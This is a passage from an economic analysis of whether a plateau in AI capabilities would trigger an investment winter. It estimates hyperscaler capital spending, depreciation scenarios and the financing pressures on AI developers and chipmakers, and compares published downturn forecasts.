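
where *C* is capital spending, *L* the life of the equipment in years, *K* the capital invested and *r* the yearly cost of that capital. Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend about $420 billion between them in 2026. If the equipment lasts six years and capital costs 10% a year, that spending has to bring in $112 billion a year before running costs. In the third quarter their cloud revenue was running about $114 billion a year higher than twelve months earlier.

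By this rough test, one year's growth in cloud sales pays for one year's equipment but leaves almost nothing for electricity and staff. The test is too harsh in some ways, since buildings last much longer than six years and much of the new equipment had yet to bring in revenue. It suggests that even if AI stops improving, the two companies can justify a good part of what they have already spent, but they need sales to keep growing to justify spending more each year.

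Meta's plans depend more directly on technical progress. According to Fitzgerald, the company told investors that its Muse models take a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It needs that improvement for Muse to become profitable. But costs might keep falling after capabilities level off, so even Meta's plans could survive some kinds of plateau.

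The first premise therefore holds better for planned increases in spending than for current spending. Wachter and Wachter also consider planned spending, and estimate that AI has to become 2.7 times as productive to justify the amount projected through 2027.

### Whether investors would recognise a plateau

Many people thought AI progress was slowing in 2024 and 2025. In August 2024, one AI researcher was 80% certain that existing techniques could not produce models that reason and plan efficiently, and doubted that investment would last unless the leading developers delivered these abilities soon. OpenAI released its first reasoning models the next month. In October 2025, online commentators were still arguing that developers had little more to gain from training larger models, because each increase in computing brought less benefit and cost more, and because training data were running out.

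Yet the largest cloud and internet companies raised their capital spending from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion the next year and $416 billion the year after that, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The figure for 2026 is $777 billion. AI capabilities were improving faster over the same period. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024. METR's time horizon was about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

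The plateau did not happen, so this episode does not show how investors would respond to one. It does show that companies can ignore talk of a slowdown for two years, and that well-informed people can misjudge the direction of progress as it happens. They could presumably also miss a real plateau for a year or more.

The choice of measure makes it harder to tell whether capabilities have stopped improving. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue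 that the length of real tasks AI can handle reliably is growing much more slowly than METR's results imply.

METR's trend has proved more robust than its individual time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in those task times as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An investor could therefore be fairly confident that AI is improving on METR's tasks and still not know how much of that improvement customers will notice.

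Investors may respond to sales long before they agree on whether capabilities have stopped improving. OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stalled. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. Hindustan Times reported that people familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of its next model, GPT-6.2. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

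Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell within hours of the news. Clubic's *Accueil mitigé de GPT-6.2* reports falls of about 6% for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and 4.1% for Oracle. Investors might learn of an industry-wide plateau in the same way, through a run of disappointing sales figures. But a price war between companies whose models were still improving would also produce disappointing sales figures, and investors would find it hard to tell the two apart.

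### Whether existing uses could sustain the spending

Most customers are still learning to use the AI they already have. Wang and Chen cite experiments in which AI made writers and customer-support staff more productive. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that many companies use AI but struggle to get beyond trials. Gartner found that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents. AI sales could therefore grow for years without better models, much as new customers kept car sales growing while the Model T stayed the same.

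Heavy users' consumption also suggests how far demand could grow. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent services a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. These researchers are specialists and pay nothing for their own company's product, so few other workers will reach that level. Some of the increase may also come from better agents. But if workers at ordinary businesses ever used a small fraction as much, those businesses would need far more computing than they do now.

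Competition is the main reason to doubt that sales would keep growing. If the best models stopped improving, weaker developers would catch up, as Chevrolet caught up with Ford, and customers could choose on price. OpenAI and Anthropic have already cut the prices of some models, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. If prices kept falling, customers might use more AI every year while its developers earned less.

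A plateau would also save developers money, at least at first. Anthropic earned $1.70 in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on computing, which implies that computing cost it about $9.9 billion. Some of that goes on developing new models, and a developer could stop this spending if it saw no prospect of a better model. Cloud companies and chipmakers would then lose revenue. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went on experiments, so a plateau might reduce demand for data centres even if developers kept all their customers. But developers might instead run more experiments to try to get past the plateau.

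### How far spending would fall

The accelerator formula, *I* = (*g* + *d*) × *K*, gives a rough amount for each of these possibilities. The estimates below use Vanguard's figures for yearly spending since 2020. About 65% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending goes to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest goes to data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. These lifespans imply that about 12 to 16% of the capital wears out each year.

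At 15% annual depreciation, the companies would have about $1,580 billion of capital at the end of 2026, 68% more than a year before. The table shows what they would spend in 2027 if demand for computing kept growing at 68% a year, grew half as fast or stopped growing. The percentages compare that spending with the $777 billion spent in 2026.

| Share wearing out each year | Growth continues | Growth halves | Growth stops |
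|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,290 billion (+66%) | $730 billion (−6%) | $170 billion (−78%) |
| 15% | $1,300 billion (+68%) | $770 billion (−1%) | $240 billion (−70%) |
| 25% | $1,320 billion (+70%) | $840 billion (+8%) | $350 billion (−55%) |

The calculation assumes that capital has to grow in step with demand, that companies have no idle equipment and that prices stay the same. It counts all the companies' capital spending, including what they spend on other businesses, and leaves out anything they installed before 2020.

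If demand stopped growing, spending would fall by more than half at any of these wear-out rates, enough for an investment winter if spending stayed that low for several years. But in the middle row it would fall only to its 2024 level, which people at the time considered a boom. This resembles the retrenchment Ohlander thought possible in 1984, except that it would undo only about two years of growth.

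If growth halved, spending would hardly change, because the companies would be expanding a much larger stock of equipment at a slower rate. The forecasts that Vanguard collects imply a similar gradual slowdown, with spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. If 15% of the companies' capital wears out each year, their capital would grow by 55% in 2027 but by only 16% in 2030. A plateau that slowed growth in demand gradually therefore need not reduce spending.

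The formula also assumes that a steady share of the equipment wears out each year, but almost half of this stock dates from 2026. Suppose instead that every server lasts exactly six years, that servers always make up 65% of spending, and that nobody needs new buildings. If demand stopped growing, the companies would buy only $85 billion of servers in 2027, to replace those from 2021. They would spend less than $160 billion a year until 2031, when spending would rise to $270 billion, followed by $505 billion in 2032. The winter would last about five years, until the equipment bought during the boom wore out.

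Existing contracts would limit the fall in investment in the early years. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Nvidia had commitments of $390 billion to its own suppliers, including $203 billion for its next financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Companies can renegotiate or break such contracts, but doing so is usually expensive.

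Hardware prices would probably fall too. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to higher memory chip prices. If orders collapsed, memory would become cheaper again, so the number of machines companies bought would fall by less than their spending.

### Whether the funders could wait

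Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for AI out of their profits and have plenty left over. In the first nine months of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta took in $401.7 billion from their operations and spent $257.4 billion on capital. In the same months of 2026, they took in $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial report. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in that period, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks a year earlier.

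Without lenders and new shareholders, these four companies could therefore just about maintain their recent spending, but they could not increase it. They would also have nothing left for their existing shareholders, who are already uneasy. At the end of October 2026, the four lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results, mostly because of the cost of AI. Their combined spending plans for 2026 are still only slightly lower than in July, and the reduction is due to late deliveries of capacity by Microsoft's suppliers. Amazon and Alphabet still expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

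Further growth depends increasingly on debt. Those four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites Bank of America's estimate that the biggest cloud companies will make $1,163 billion of capital investments in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in. Lenders could therefore slow the expansion, but removing all $163 billion would reduce spending by only 14%, far too little to count as an investment winter.

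AI developers depend much more on investors. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and had a little over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It recently cut its latest funding round to $20 billion, from a target of $30 billion or more. Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments. The $81 billion it raised when it listed its shares in November 2026 would cover about a sixth of that.

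Anthropic's position is the easier of the two, since it made an adjusted operating profit of 11% in the third quarter. Investors still disagree about what it is worth. While it was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, the research firm New Constructs valued it at $150 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). The shares fell below their offer price soon after the listing, then rose to 45% above it by early December. The listing raised $81 billion, but it might have raised far less if investors had lost faith in AI by then.

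Financial trouble at the AI developers would spread to the cloud companies that sell them computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend almost $1.3 trillion, and the cloud companies are building data centres to meet that demand. If either developer ran out of money, the cloud companies would lose revenue and be left with too much equipment. That would reduce the profits that are supposed to let them wait out a plateau.

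Chipmakers have also begun to finance their customers. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) reports that Nvidia holds $109.7 billion in other companies. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting.

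This kind of financing can make demand look stronger than it is. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $1 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Nvidia's holdings equal more than a third of its revenue for the past nine months, but their value includes gains in share prices, and not every company it owns a stake in buys its chips. Nvidia's profits come from the same spending that they help to finance, so in a plateau it would have less financing to offer just when its customers needed more.

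Some funders could therefore wait much longer than others for a return. About 56% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in its latest quarter went to the biggest cloud and internet companies, most of which have large profits from other products. The rest went to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, some of which would have to stop buying as soon as their lenders stopped lending.

### What the forecasts measure

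Published forecasts of an AI downturn range from very unlikely to almost certain, largely because they are about different events. In spring 2023, one forum writer gave a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. A year or so later, another put the chance of a downturn at 80% or more, and for a while at over 90%, but defined it as a "large reduction" in investment together with a crash in AI shares within five years, both lasting at least three months. A 30% fall in investment lasting six months could meet the second definition but would be far too small for the first.

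The 5% estimate also looks out of date. The forecaster made it in 2023, when the largest technology companies were spending $154 billion a year on capital and investment had little room to fall. If investment halved from $777 billion, it would still be two and a half times as high as it was then. Such a fall could be much more likely than 5% even if AI doesn't fail, because demand for computing would only have to stop growing for a few years.

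Goldfarb's maximum bubble score for AI concerns share prices, and so does much of Wang and Chen's paper. They find high valuations best supported at the leading chipmakers and cloud companies, which already have large revenues. They see more risk in data centres built on speculation, privately owned AI developers and start-ups that resell other companies' models. But they warn that even chipmakers are exposed, because customers may order more than they need during a shortage to be sure of getting enough, and the extra orders disappear once supply catches up. Nvidia's sales could then fall sharply even if its customers were using as much computing as before.

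Benjamin Todd, who has written about how a crash in AI shares would affect AI's development, at first thought that shares could crash without much effect on investment, because the big cloud companies' revenues do not rise and fall much with the economy. He has since become less confident, because companies now spend far more relative to their revenue and borrow more of what they spend.

### A crash that causes the plateau

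A financial crash could also cause AI capabilities to level off, as Leicht argued. One of Todd's readers thought a crash would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI's progress depends on rapid growth in computing power and in the number of researchers. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in spending on computing would slow AI considerably, but pointed out that past investment has already paid for much of the coming growth. If companies cut their budgets now, the effect on capabilities might take a couple of years to appear, and new advances could attract more money in the meantime.

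A simple calculation supports Todd on the delay. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60% of all capacity comes from the latest year. If companies then bought half as much as the year before, total capacity would still grow by about 30%, ignoring wear, compared with 150% if purchases had kept growing as before.

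Developers would probably still improve their models with 30% more computing, but they could not keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year without taking computing away from customers. After a year or two, progress would depend mainly on better methods. Todd's reader found the point about delay convincing and came to think falling investment and slowing progress were less likely to drive each other down.

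Progress could also slow for lack of money without any crash. The largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million, and by 2025 the cost had grown about 300-fold. One forecaster who expects rapid progress has pointed out that another increase of that size would bring it to around $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. He or she expects "a bit of an AI winter" if AI has not transformed the economy by then. If spending levels off after 2027, as forecast, companies' yearly purchases of computing power can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper. Capabilities might then level off while investment stayed at more than a trillion dollars a year.
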